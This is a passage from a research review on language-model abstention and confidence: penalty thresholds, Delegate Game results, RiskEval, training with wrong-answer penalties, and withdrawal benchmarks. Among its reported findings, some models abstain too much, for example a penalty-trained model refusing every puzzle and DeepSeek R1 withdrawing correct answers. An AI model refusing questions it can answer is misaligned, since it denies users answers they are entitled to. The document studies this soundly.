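Gemma's gap is small and may not exist. The table's coverage and accuracy are calculated from the paper's counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but the paper reports 68.8% coverage and 60.5% accuracy. Those figures would be correct if the shares of wrong answers and abstentions had been swapped, and Gemma would then be within a point of what its confidence could achieve. The paper's 73.1% accuracy for Qwen also doesn't match its counts, but the difference is too small to close Qwen's gap.

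For the other three models, confidence influenced abstention, but the models still used it poorly. Confidence can be the best available predictor of whether a model abstains even when the two are only weakly related.

### What else the decisions follow

Part of the explanation may be that abstention also depends on a model's stated confidence, which is a worse signal than token probability. Kumaran and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence in its Phase 1 answer. This stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60, but it helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers controlled for token-probability confidence. Kumaran's later study examines this pattern more closely.

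The size of GPT-4o's gap depends on which confidence signal its abstention decisions are compared with. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.546. Abstaining whenever stated confidence fell below a cut-off would give an accuracy of only about 67% at the same coverage, estimated by the same method. GPT-4o's own decisions did slightly better, so a study that measured only stated confidence would have found no gap.

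The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1. One probe predicted whether Gemma would abstain in Phase 2, and the part of its prediction that the two confidence signals could not explain still had an AUROC of 0.77. Another probe predicted whether the answer was right, but it reached only 0.59, and the part of its prediction that confidence could not explain predicted abstention about as well as chance (0.51). Gemma's activations evidently contain something that leads to abstention and has little to do with being wrong. Kumaran and colleagues could not identify it, though they found that question difficulty, topic and the spread of probability across the four answers did not account for it.

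### The choice of models and prompts

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2. It is hard to fit a curve to so few abstentions, but this criterion also excludes the clearest cases of the gap, which are models that have informative confidence but almost never abstain. The finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that were willing to abstain.

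The Phase 4 result for Gemma also depended on how the prompt was selected. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. With that paraphrase, Gemma abstained every time at that threshold. Seven of the 20 produced less than 80% abstention there, although the instruction amounted to "always abstain". Gemma can follow a threshold when the wording is favourable, but its compliance in the main experiment is not typical of how it responds to such instructions.

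Another problem is that the Phase 2 prompt could raise abstention without changing the model's confidence or its ability to detect errors. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although all of them had one. A model may therefore have abstained because it concluded that the right answer was missing, which is a judgement about answerability. It may also have been following the prompt's advice that "It's better to be safe than sorry".

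The prompt also didn't specify a penalty for wrong answers. An implicit threshold of 77% would be ideal if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 points for every point a right answer earned, but far too high if wrong answers had no penalty. The comparison at matched coverage avoids this problem because it measures only whether GPT-4o skipped the right questions.

### Abstention caused by an "Unknown" option

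Offering a way to abstain can itself change a model's behaviour. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic questions. Each question asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises, and each had a definite answer. The models answered first with only those two options, then with "Unknown" as a third.

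Given "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of questions, and their accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got 66.1% right, compared with 50% by chance. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

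Ling and colleagues conclude that this abstention is largely an artifact of the prompt. They reason that the model either knows the answer to a question or guesses with a 50% chance of success. If it knows a share α of the answers, then

share correct = α + ½(1 − α)

and 66.1% correct means that α is about 32%. On this view, the models knew the answer in about a third of the cases where they abstained.

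However, the formula assumes there is no partial knowledge. A model with a 66% chance of being right on each of these questions would produce the same result without knowing any answer for certain. Abstaining would then be better if a wrong answer lost more than about two points.

The models also chose fairly well when to abstain. They answered 65.5% of the questions and got 59.5% of the total right, so their accuracy was about 91% on the questions they answered, compared with 66% on those they had skipped. The extra option clearly prompted the abstentions, but the models' uncertainty seems to have influenced which questions they skipped.

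In logic, "Unknown" can also mean that the premises don't settle whether the conclusion is true, and this is the right answer to some questions in both datasets. On 300 such questions from each dataset, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. When Ling and colleagues asked the models to explain their abstentions on the ordinary questions, the explanations almost always cited a problem with the question rather than a lack of ability. The researchers interpret this as a failure by the models to recognize what they could do. But the models may have made a mistake in logic and concluded that the premises were insufficient, in which case "Unknown" was a wrong answer and not an abstention.

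The effect almost disappeared on four sets of four-option questions, where no model chose "Unknown" more than 7.4% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano got 50.6% right on LogiQA, a set of reasoning questions from civil-service exams, yet when it could choose "Unknown" it did so on 5.6% of them and got about 44% wrong. The same model chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of the questions in one of the true-or-false sets, so its willingness to abstain depends on more than how likely it is to be wrong.

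This comparison is also relevant to the abstention rates of 27% to 82% that Kumaran and colleagues found with four-option questions. Adding an option was apparently not enough to produce such high rates, so the warning in their prompt probably contributed. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and questions.

### The Delegate Game

A model's choices can also be evidence of self-knowledge, even when it isn't asked how confident it is. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a test they are likely to fail. In the Delegate Game, the model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible as a team. The teammate is fictional, but the prompt includes an invented record of its performance on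 50 earlier questions, from which the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy.

This gives the model a clear reason to decline. It should delegate the questions its teammate is more likely to get right and answer the rest. If the model in the earlier invented example had a teammate who was right half the time, the team would get about 500 of the 1,000 questions right whether the model answered everything or delegated everything. The model could raise the total to 620 by answering only when its confidence was 0.5 or higher and delegating the other questions.

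Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Each model first answered all the questions without a teammate. The main measure was the correlation between getting a question right in that first run and choosing to answer it in the game, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The correlation was significant for many models but did not exceed 0.3 for any of them.

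A low correlation could mean that the model ignores its confidence or that its confidence is uninformative. In the first run, the AUROC of token-probability confidence ranged from 0.5 to 0.75, so even a model that followed this signal perfectly would often have delegated the wrong questions. Ackerman also compared the decisions with how widely the model had spread its probability over the options, regardless of whether its answer was right. This correlation better measures whether models use the signal they have. It reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, which still left much of the signal unused.

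Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. The OpenAI models had a significant bias towards answering in all but one comparison. Models also relied on misleading features of the questions. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they answered these more accurately than average.

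The game also relies on two runs, and when models chose to answer, their answer differed from their first-run answer nearly 30% of the time. Excluding the questions where the answer changed reduced the advantage of newer and stronger models but did not remove it.

Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, these reports tracked visible signs of difficulty more closely than the delegation decisions did, and tracked the spread of the model's own probabilities less closely. A simpler game, in which a right answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost one and passing earned nothing, gave broadly similar results. But decisions in this game depended more than delegation did on how hard the model thought the question would be for an educated person. Delegation may therefore be a slightly better test of what a model knows about its own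 errors, though visible difficulty also influenced delegation decisions.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices made the team more accurate than its stronger member alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets. In most other cases, the team would have done substantially better if its stronger member had answered every question.

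## Experiments that state a penalty for wrong answers

The teammate in the Delegate Game gives a model a reason to decline, but the model has to estimate the teammate's accuracy from a list of past results. Researchers can set the penalty for an error more directly by writing a scoring rule into the prompt. They can then calculate, for any level of confidence, whether answering has a higher expected score than declining.

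### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention earns nothing. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

This is above zero only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold.

| Penalty λ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
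| Answering threshold | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

As the penalty grows, the threshold rises quickly at first and then levels off. A tenfold increase in the penalty, from 10 to 100, raises the threshold by only 0.08. A model with a confidence of 0.8 in every answer should abstain on every question at both penalties, so a flat abstention rate in that range isn't always a mistake.

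Conversely, a threshold t corresponds to a penalty of t/(1 − t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that tests state both numbers in the prompt. It argues that one model could then be the best at every threshold, whereas without a stated threshold any imperfect model must trade errors against abstentions. Researchers could check whether a model follows the rule by comparing its accuracy and error rate across thresholds, without asking for its confidence.

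### Choosing the wrong questions and answering too many

With a penalty of 1, the model in the invented example scores 60 points. It would score 104 if it answered the same number of questions but chose them as well as possible, and 240 if it followed the best policy. It therefore loses 180 points, 44 by skipping the wrong questions and 136 by answering too many.

The 44-point loss measures how poorly the model uses its confidence signal to choose which questions to answer. A general instruction to be more cautious would not recover those points if the model skipped more questions in the same haphazard way. The 136-point loss measures the effect of a wrong overall level of willingness to answer, which a different threshold could correct even if the confidence signal stayed the same.

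If the model ignores the penalty and behaves the same way throughout, the balance between the two losses depends on the penalty.

| Penalty λ | Model's score | Best score at 87% coverage | Best score at any coverage | Lost by choosing the wrong questions | Lost by answering too many or too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 465 | 487 | 500 | 22 | 13 |
| 1 | 60 | 104 | 240 | 44 | 136 |
| 3 | −750 | −662 | 120 | 88 | 782 |
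| 10 | −3,585 | −3,343 | 0 | 242 | 3,343 |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

At a penalty of 10, the best policy is to abstain on every question, and only 7% of the loss comes from choosing poorly which questions to answer. A large loss under a severe penalty therefore mostly shows that the model answers too often. It is weak evidence of whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

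### Policy consistency and regret

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, introduce two measures that compare a model's decisions with its stated confidence. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model does what the answering threshold prescribes for that confidence. Regret is the expected score that the model gives up on the other questions:

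regret = (1 + λ) × |confidence − answering threshold|

Dividing by 1 + λ gives normalized regret, which is zero when the decision matches the rule and otherwise equals the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold.

In the invented example with a penalty of 1, the model's decisions match the rule on 670 questions, a policy consistency of 67%. Because its confidence is perfectly calibrated, its total regret of 180 points equals the points it lost.

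The overconfident version of the model reports a confidence 0.25 higher but makes the same decisions, so it still scores 60 points. Its decisions look better, however, with policy consistency rising to 79% and regret falling to 65 points. Answering at a true confidence of 0.3 now looks correct because the model reports 0.55. Overconfidence also weakens any outside rule that relies on the reported confidence. For example, answering whenever it is at least 0.5 would score 160 points instead of 240.

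### Ten models under penalties from 0.1 to 100

In their evaluation, RiskEval, Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They took questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the prompt, they stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "ABSTAIN", but not the answering threshold, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence. They tested each penalty on all of GPQA Diamond and on 128 questions from each of the other two sets.

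Abstention and average stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Wang and colleagues then tried a second prompt that told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this also made almost no difference.

They also applied the answering threshold themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough. This raised every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam when the penalty was 10 or more.

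| Model | Mean stated confidence | Calibration error | Normalized regret | Utility, own decisions | Utility, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.025 | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.059 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.069 | −0.86 | −0.30 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.084 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.097 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
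| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.117 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.135 | −0.84 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.159 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.174 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.368 | −0.69 | −0.00 |

*Utility is the average score per question divided by 1 + λ. Always abstaining scores zero.*

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to use it to make good decisions. The flat abstention rates support the claim about decisions, but the evidence from this benchmark that the models have useful information is much weaker.

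### What overconfidence does to the result

Qwen3-Next-Think has the lowest regret of the ten models, so its decisions fit its stated confidence best, but its utility is −0.79. A wrong answer loses slightly less than one point after the division by 1 + λ, so the model must have answered more than 79% of the questions incorrectly. It reported an average confidence of 0.94, which is close to or above the thresholds that these penalties imply, so answering adds little or nothing to its regret.

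GPT-5-nano has by far the highest regret and a better score. Across the ten models, the higher a model's mean stated confidence, the lower its regret tends to be (rank correlation −0.97). On these questions, regret mostly reflects how much confidence a model states, and it is lowest for the most overconfident models.

The outside rule helped because it made the models answer less, but all ten still score below zero with it, so refusing every question would have been better in every case. GPT-4.1-mini answered far too often, and its stated confidence seems to contain no information about which answers were right. The area under its accuracy–coverage curve is 0.049, while random confidence would give an area equal to the model's accuracy, which must have been at least about 0.066 given its mean confidence and calibration error.

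GPQA Diamond provides better evidence of a gap. GPT-5-mini's calibration error was only 0.09 at penalties of 10 or more, and its confidence ranked its answers well, with an area of 0.91 compared with an accuracy of roughly 0.8. But its decisions matched the threshold on just 16% of questions. Here the model reported enough doubt to justify abstaining but answered anyway. Its utility was −0.18 with its own decisions and 0.007 with the outside rule, which is barely better than refusing every question.

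Regret can also exaggerate the gap when a model is underconfident. GPT-5-nano solved nearly all the GSM8K problems but reported an average confidence of only 0.81. At high penalties, its decisions matched the threshold on only 2% of problems, yet the outside rule slightly lowered its score, because the model was right to answer and its stated confidence was too low.

The averages over all penalties also obscure how much consistency depends on where the threshold falls. At a penalty of 0.1, a model that always answers is almost perfectly consistent because the threshold is only 0.09. Consistency then drops sharply between penalties of 5 and 10, which Wang and colleagues describe as a transition into unstable behaviour. The same drop would occur in a model that never changed its behaviour, because the threshold would rise above its usual confidence reports of around 0.85 or 0.9.

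A rule applied outside the model can do better with calibrated confidence. Terven and colleagues compared several ways of applying thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 to Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. They scored a right answer as 1 minus the threshold and a wrong answer as minus the threshold, which gives the same best policy as a penalty of λ.

| Method | Coverage | Share of answers that were wrong | Utility |
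|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt states the threshold and the model decides | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Outside rule, raw P(True) | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Outside rule, calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Always abstain | 0% | none given | 0 |

Calibration left the ranking of answers unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.78 before and after. It changed only the level of the confidence values, yet the rule went from scoring worse than refusing everything to scoring slightly better. The negative scores in RiskEval may therefore come largely from using uncalibrated confidence. The gain disappeared on NQ-Open, where the calibrated rule's utility was −0.031.

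### Evidence that doesn't depend on stated confidence

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found the same lack of response to penalties, without using confidence scores. They told 11 models the penalty for a wrong answer (1, 5, 25 or 100), allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA and the medical exam dataset MedQA. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

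At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong loses about nine points per question, whereas always abstaining would score zero. Answering everything is therefore a mistake even for a model that can't tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The results show that the models answer too often, but they can't show whether the models could have identified the risky questions, so they don't measure the gap between knowledge and behaviour.

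In other experiments, instructions have greatly changed how often models abstain, so Mohamadi and colleagues go too far in taking the result to mean that instructions in a prompt cannot override training that rewards answering.

### Why instructed thresholds seemed to work

In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but the ten models in RiskEval hardly reacted to penalties that imply almost the same range of thresholds. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

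One possible explanation is that RiskEval's models had to derive the confidence they needed from the penalty, while Kumaran and colleagues told their models what it was. Two earlier studies described by Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, give this explanation some support. In a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold stated in the prompt rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Wu and colleagues stated rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions, and found that models made better choices when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

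But Wu and colleagues also found that frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, even without that help. The need to calculate a threshold therefore can't be the only reason that RiskEval found almost no response to the penalty.

How a model gives its decision may also matter. Kumaran and colleagues asked the models to estimate their confidence silently before choosing a digit, and the digit for abstaining was as easy to produce as any other. RiskEval asked each model to "Provide your best answer in your own words" and then state its confidence, so a model that followed this order would already have answered when it stated its confidence. The second prompt added an instruction to use that confidence but kept the request for a best answer.

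Abstention also stayed flat on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, so the multiple-choice format alone is not enough to make models respond to the stated penalty. The format can still change how readily a model answers. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, attributes differences between multiple-choice and short-answer results partly to how the format interacts with each model's decision threshold.

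The choice of models is harder to rule out as an explanation. Both experiments used different versions of models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families. For Qwen3-Next, RiskEval used a reasoning version, while Kumaran and colleagues used the ordinary one. Prompt selection can explain only the result for Gemma 3 27B, because the other three models responded to the original prompt.

### Testing the wording and the threshold separately

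Moon's own experiment separates the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold. It tests 12 versions, from different stages of training, of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts for 500 short factual questions stated a threshold and the credit for abstaining. In half the conditions, they also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

At a threshold of 0.75, that extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the instruction required more abstention at a higher threshold.

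An average can hide changes that cancel out, so Moon also followed individual questions. A model with a fixed probability of being right should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. On average, the models did this or something equally inconsistent on 13.5% of questions, and on 40.1% in the worst case. The wording of the threshold might change a model's confidence, so these inconsistencies don't prove that the models ignored their confidence.

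Given this result, a change in abstention is weak evidence that a model is following a threshold. The calculation is also a less convincing explanation, at least for small models, because these models were given the threshold and still failed to follow it. When Moon stated the rule as a point penalty equivalent to 0.75, abstention was 24%, close to the 20% with the threshold wording. Two paraphrases of the rule gave 35% and 10%, so paraphrasing changed abstention more than switching from a threshold to a penalty did.

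Moon then removed the need for the models to judge their own answers. The prompt gave a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, and the model chose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. They scored 0.18 when the prompt contained only the numbers. When the prompt included a candidate answer, some models also relied on their own assessment of it, so that test doesn't entirely isolate their ability to compare two numbers.

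Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this test and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But in the abstention format, where they had to decide about their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4. A model may be able to apply a threshold to a probability given in the prompt without applying it to its own confidence.

Moon's experiment also shows that models can abstain too much. At a threshold of 0.5, the models answered only 7% of questions in the abstention format, compared with 46% under an outside rule based on calibrated P(True). On the scale of the invented example, they scored about 50 points per 1,000 questions in the abstention format and about 184 under the rule. At matched coverage, Moon found no clear difference in how well the two methods chose questions, so most of the gain probably came from answering more.

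The rule had this advantage only when it was calibrated on graded answers from the same set of questions. When Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular subjects, the rule scored lower than always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75. Under the original wording, comparisons of which questions the models chose to answer also changed with the automatic grader and with how Moon handled answers that differed between prompts, so these comparisons are poor evidence for or against the models' use of their own confidence.

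Moon's results don't settle the disagreement between RiskEval and Kumaran and colleagues, because Moon tested much smaller models than most of those in the other two experiments and compared the penalty wording with the threshold wording at only one level. A decisive comparison would give the same large models the same questions, stating either a threshold (50% or 90%) or the equivalent penalty (one or nine points). It would offer abstention both as a numbered option and in free text, and fix the paraphrases in advance.

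If abstention rose with the threshold but not with the penalty, the models would be failing to convert the penalty into a threshold. If it rose under both wordings when abstaining was a numbered option, but under neither when models answered in free text, the response format would be the better explanation. Confidence measured in a separate run would then show whether the extra abstentions were on questions where the models had low confidence.

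On present evidence, the most likely explanation is a combination of the calculation and RiskEval's push towards giving an answer. Larger models do respond to thresholds, but imprecisely and in ways that depend on the prompt. RiskEval's flat abstention rates show that stating a high penalty is often not enough to change behaviour, though models may still be able to use their confidence.

### Penalties during training

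A penalty for wrong answers can also be part of training. Mohamadi and colleagues call their version reinforced hesitation. It uses TruthRL's reward, except that a wrong answer loses λ points instead of one. They trained separate copies of a model with different values of λ, so comparing them shows the effect of the penalty alone.

The first experiment used Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on roughly 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones.

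During training with a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to about 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. The model seems to have learned first to avoid answering and later which puzzles it could safely answer.

The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up refusing every puzzle and scored zero. This was not the best possible policy, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 earned 0.56 points per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with a penalty of 20. A severe penalty in training can therefore lead a model to answer too few questions even when it could achieve a better balance.

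The effect was smaller but still clear on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with Qwen3.5-4B.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | about 93% |
| 10 | about 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

*The approximate values are calculations from the published rates.*

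Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers by about 9 percentage points and right answers by 26. This improves the score only if errors are heavily penalized. The score per problem rises from about −0.25 to +0.35 with a penalty of 10, but falls from 0.77 to 0.60 with a penalty of 1. If the answers had stayed the same, the model would have answered about a quarter of the skipped problems incorrectly, compared with 11% of all problems. Training may also have changed the answers, so this is only a rough measure of how well the model chose which problems to skip.

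Mohamadi and colleagues trained one more model with a penalty that varied from problem to problem and was stated in the prompt. Its abstention rose steadily with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty equal to the average of the varying ones did slightly better, which suggests that much of the variation acted as noise during training.

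Terven and colleagues similarly found that raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by about the same amount whether or not the models' training reward depended on the threshold (2.0 points when it did, 2.2 when it did not). They suggest this may be because the training method compares the rewards for several responses to the same question. If every response is an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the rewards equally and leaves the comparison unchanged, so the model can learn from the threshold only when some of its responses are abstentions.

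Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, one of the small open models, on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 17% of questions at a new threshold of 0.3 but 31% at 0.5, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. Training on four thresholds made coverage, the share of questions answered, fall steadily as the threshold rose. For both trained models, however, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt brought coverage at 0.75 back above 90%. When Moon stated the rule in points, the model trained on two thresholds also failed to answer less as the penalty grew.

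Developers can avoid this difficulty by training the model to state its confidence accurately and applying the threshold for answering afterwards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach after finding that training with randomly chosen thresholds was unstable. Its reward averages the score over many possible thresholds and is highest when the model reports its true probability of being right.

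It isn't clear that this is always better. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues found that their separately trained models matched a stated-confidence model when errors carried no penalty and scored higher when they did, possibly because training with a fixed penalty can also improve the answers themselves.

### Wagers by models and people

Betting is another way to act on confidence when errors are penalized. *MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne for the research-recruitment company Prolific, compared 12 frontier models with 460 people on a benchmark of seven tasks. The tasks test whether a model or person can monitor uncertainty, act on it and learn from feedback. Only one model combined good calibration with rational wagers. People tended to be loss-averse and models overconfident.

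A loss-averse person may refuse a good bet despite estimating the odds accurately. An overconfident model may instead accept a bad bet because it overestimates its odds of winning, even if it acts perfectly on that estimate. This is a failure of calibration, and it doesn't by itself support Petrova and colleagues' claim that most models have usable confidence signals but fail to act on them.

The published summary of *MetaLoop* doesn't give the payoffs, how the researchers scored the wagers or how large the differences were, and it lists the full paper as forthcoming. Without the payoffs, nobody can calculate the threshold at which a bet was worth taking. The wagering result is therefore much weaker evidence than the results from RiskEval, whose scoring rule and prompts are public.

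## Experiments that ask the model to keep or withdraw its answer

If a model can abstain from the start, researchers need another run to get answers they can grade for the questions it skips. Koriat and Goldsmith's 1996 design avoids this because participants answered every question before deciding whether to keep each answer.

A language model can likewise answer first and then decide whether to keep or withdraw its answer. This choice differs slightly from ordinary abstention because the model has already answered, and it might keep a guess that it would not have offered if "I don't know" had been an option from the start.

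### The withdrawal difference

The main measure is the withdrawal difference, the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. If the abstentions in the invented example count as withdrawals, the model withdraws 19% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones, a difference of 0.12. A model that withdraws answers at random scores 0 on average, and one that withdraws all its wrong answers and no others scores 1.

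The withdrawal difference is the yes/no AUROC on another scale, so it has the same kind of ceiling. No policy based on the invented model's confidence could produce a difference above 0.48, and one that withdrew only 13% of answers could not exceed 0.21. A small difference may mean that the model chooses badly which answers to withdraw, that it rarely withdraws any, or that its confidence contains little information about errors.

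### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli gave 20 models 524 questions across six tasks. In five of them, the model chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was right. These five tasks covered learning rules about invented words, judging factual claims, social reasoning, attention to context, and comparing magnitudes (such as whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger).

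Averaged over the five tasks, the withdrawal difference ranged from +39.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to −1.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cacioli describes three profiles:

- Five models showed "blanket confidence", keeping at least 95% of their answers whether they were right or wrong. Four were Gemini models and the fifth was Qwen 80B Think.
- DeepSeek R1 showed "blanket withdrawal". It withdrew 91–99% of its answers, even though it scored 100% on four of the five tasks.
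- Eight models showed "selective sensitivity", with an average difference of at least 15 points.

The other six models don't fit any of these profiles on average. The classification also depends heavily on the cut-offs, and moving them by five points changes it for nine or ten of the 20 models.

Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and withdrawal difference was +0.16, which suggests almost no relationship. Cacioli nevertheless reports that the ranking by accuracy is largely the reverse of the ranking by withdrawal difference. Some models fit that description, such as GLM-5, which ranked first in accuracy and ninth in withdrawal difference, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 13th and second. Cacioli cites an earlier study of four small models as independent support for the reversal, but the complete reversal in that study disappeared when Cacioli corrected its grading.

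### Differences that depend on a few errors

Strong models got so few questions wrong that some of the differences depend on a few answers. Readers can calculate the number of errors on four of the tasks from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Average withdrawal difference | Errors in learning (98 questions) | Errors in social reasoning (116) | Errors in attention (60) | Errors in magnitudes (88) |
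|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| GLM-5 | +14.6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

*Error counts are calculations from rounded accuracy figures. The average difference also includes the task on factual claims, which has a different kind of score.*

Sonnet's difference on the magnitude task was +93.0 points, the largest that Cacioli highlights. This is consistent with Sonnet withdrawing both of its wrong answers and 6 of its 86 right ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, the difference would have been 43 points. Its average would then have fallen from 39.4 to 29.4 and its rank from first to fourth, assuming that each task counts equally. GLM-5's difference of +59.1 on social reasoning is likewise consistent with it withdrawing three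 of five wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 got every magnitude question right, so its difference on that task is undefined.

Each model answered each question only once, so it is unclear how much the results would change in another run. The results also vary greatly between tasks. On factual claims, the difference fell as model size increased across three Qwen models, from 30.1 to 21.8 to 11.2 points. Averaged over all five tasks, however, the difference was greatest for the largest model, at 31.2 points, compared with 29.5 for the smallest and 23.1 for the middle one.

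### What a difference of zero can mean

Cacioli describes blanket confidence as consistent with monitoring without control, meaning that a model has information about its errors but doesn't act on it. The withdrawal results can't show this, because there is no separate confidence signal to compare with the decisions. A model with no information about its errors would also score about zero. So would a model that had this information but had no incentive to withdraw answers, and the sample questions state no penalty for keeping a wrong answer.

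Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are slightly more informative because it withdrew about 3% of its answers. It got 17 of 362 questions wrong on the four tasks in the table, or about 5%. If most of its withdrawals had been wrong answers, its difference could have been above 50 points even with so few withdrawals. Its difference was near zero, which suggests that it also chose badly which answers to withdraw, although the number of withdrawals is too small to be sure.

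Six of the learning questions included a deliberately misleading option. 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept all their answers and bet on each one. This is a serious failure for anyone relying on the models to withdraw their mistakes. But a question that misleads a model may also make its confidence high, so the result doesn't show that the models ignored signs of error.

The sixth task does state payoffs. The model could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline and earn a quarter. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 both answered 98.6% of the questions directly, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers but do not regulate their behaviour in advance. However, answering directly has a higher expected score than declining when the chance of being right is above 25%, and a higher one than even a perfect hint when it is above 50%. Sonnet scored 0.910,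 which is consistent with 65 right answers out of 71 direct ones. If it had known which six would be wrong and asked for a hint on each, its score could have risen only to about 0.95. Answering nearly everything was close to the best policy for a model this accurate, so it is weak evidence of poor regulation.

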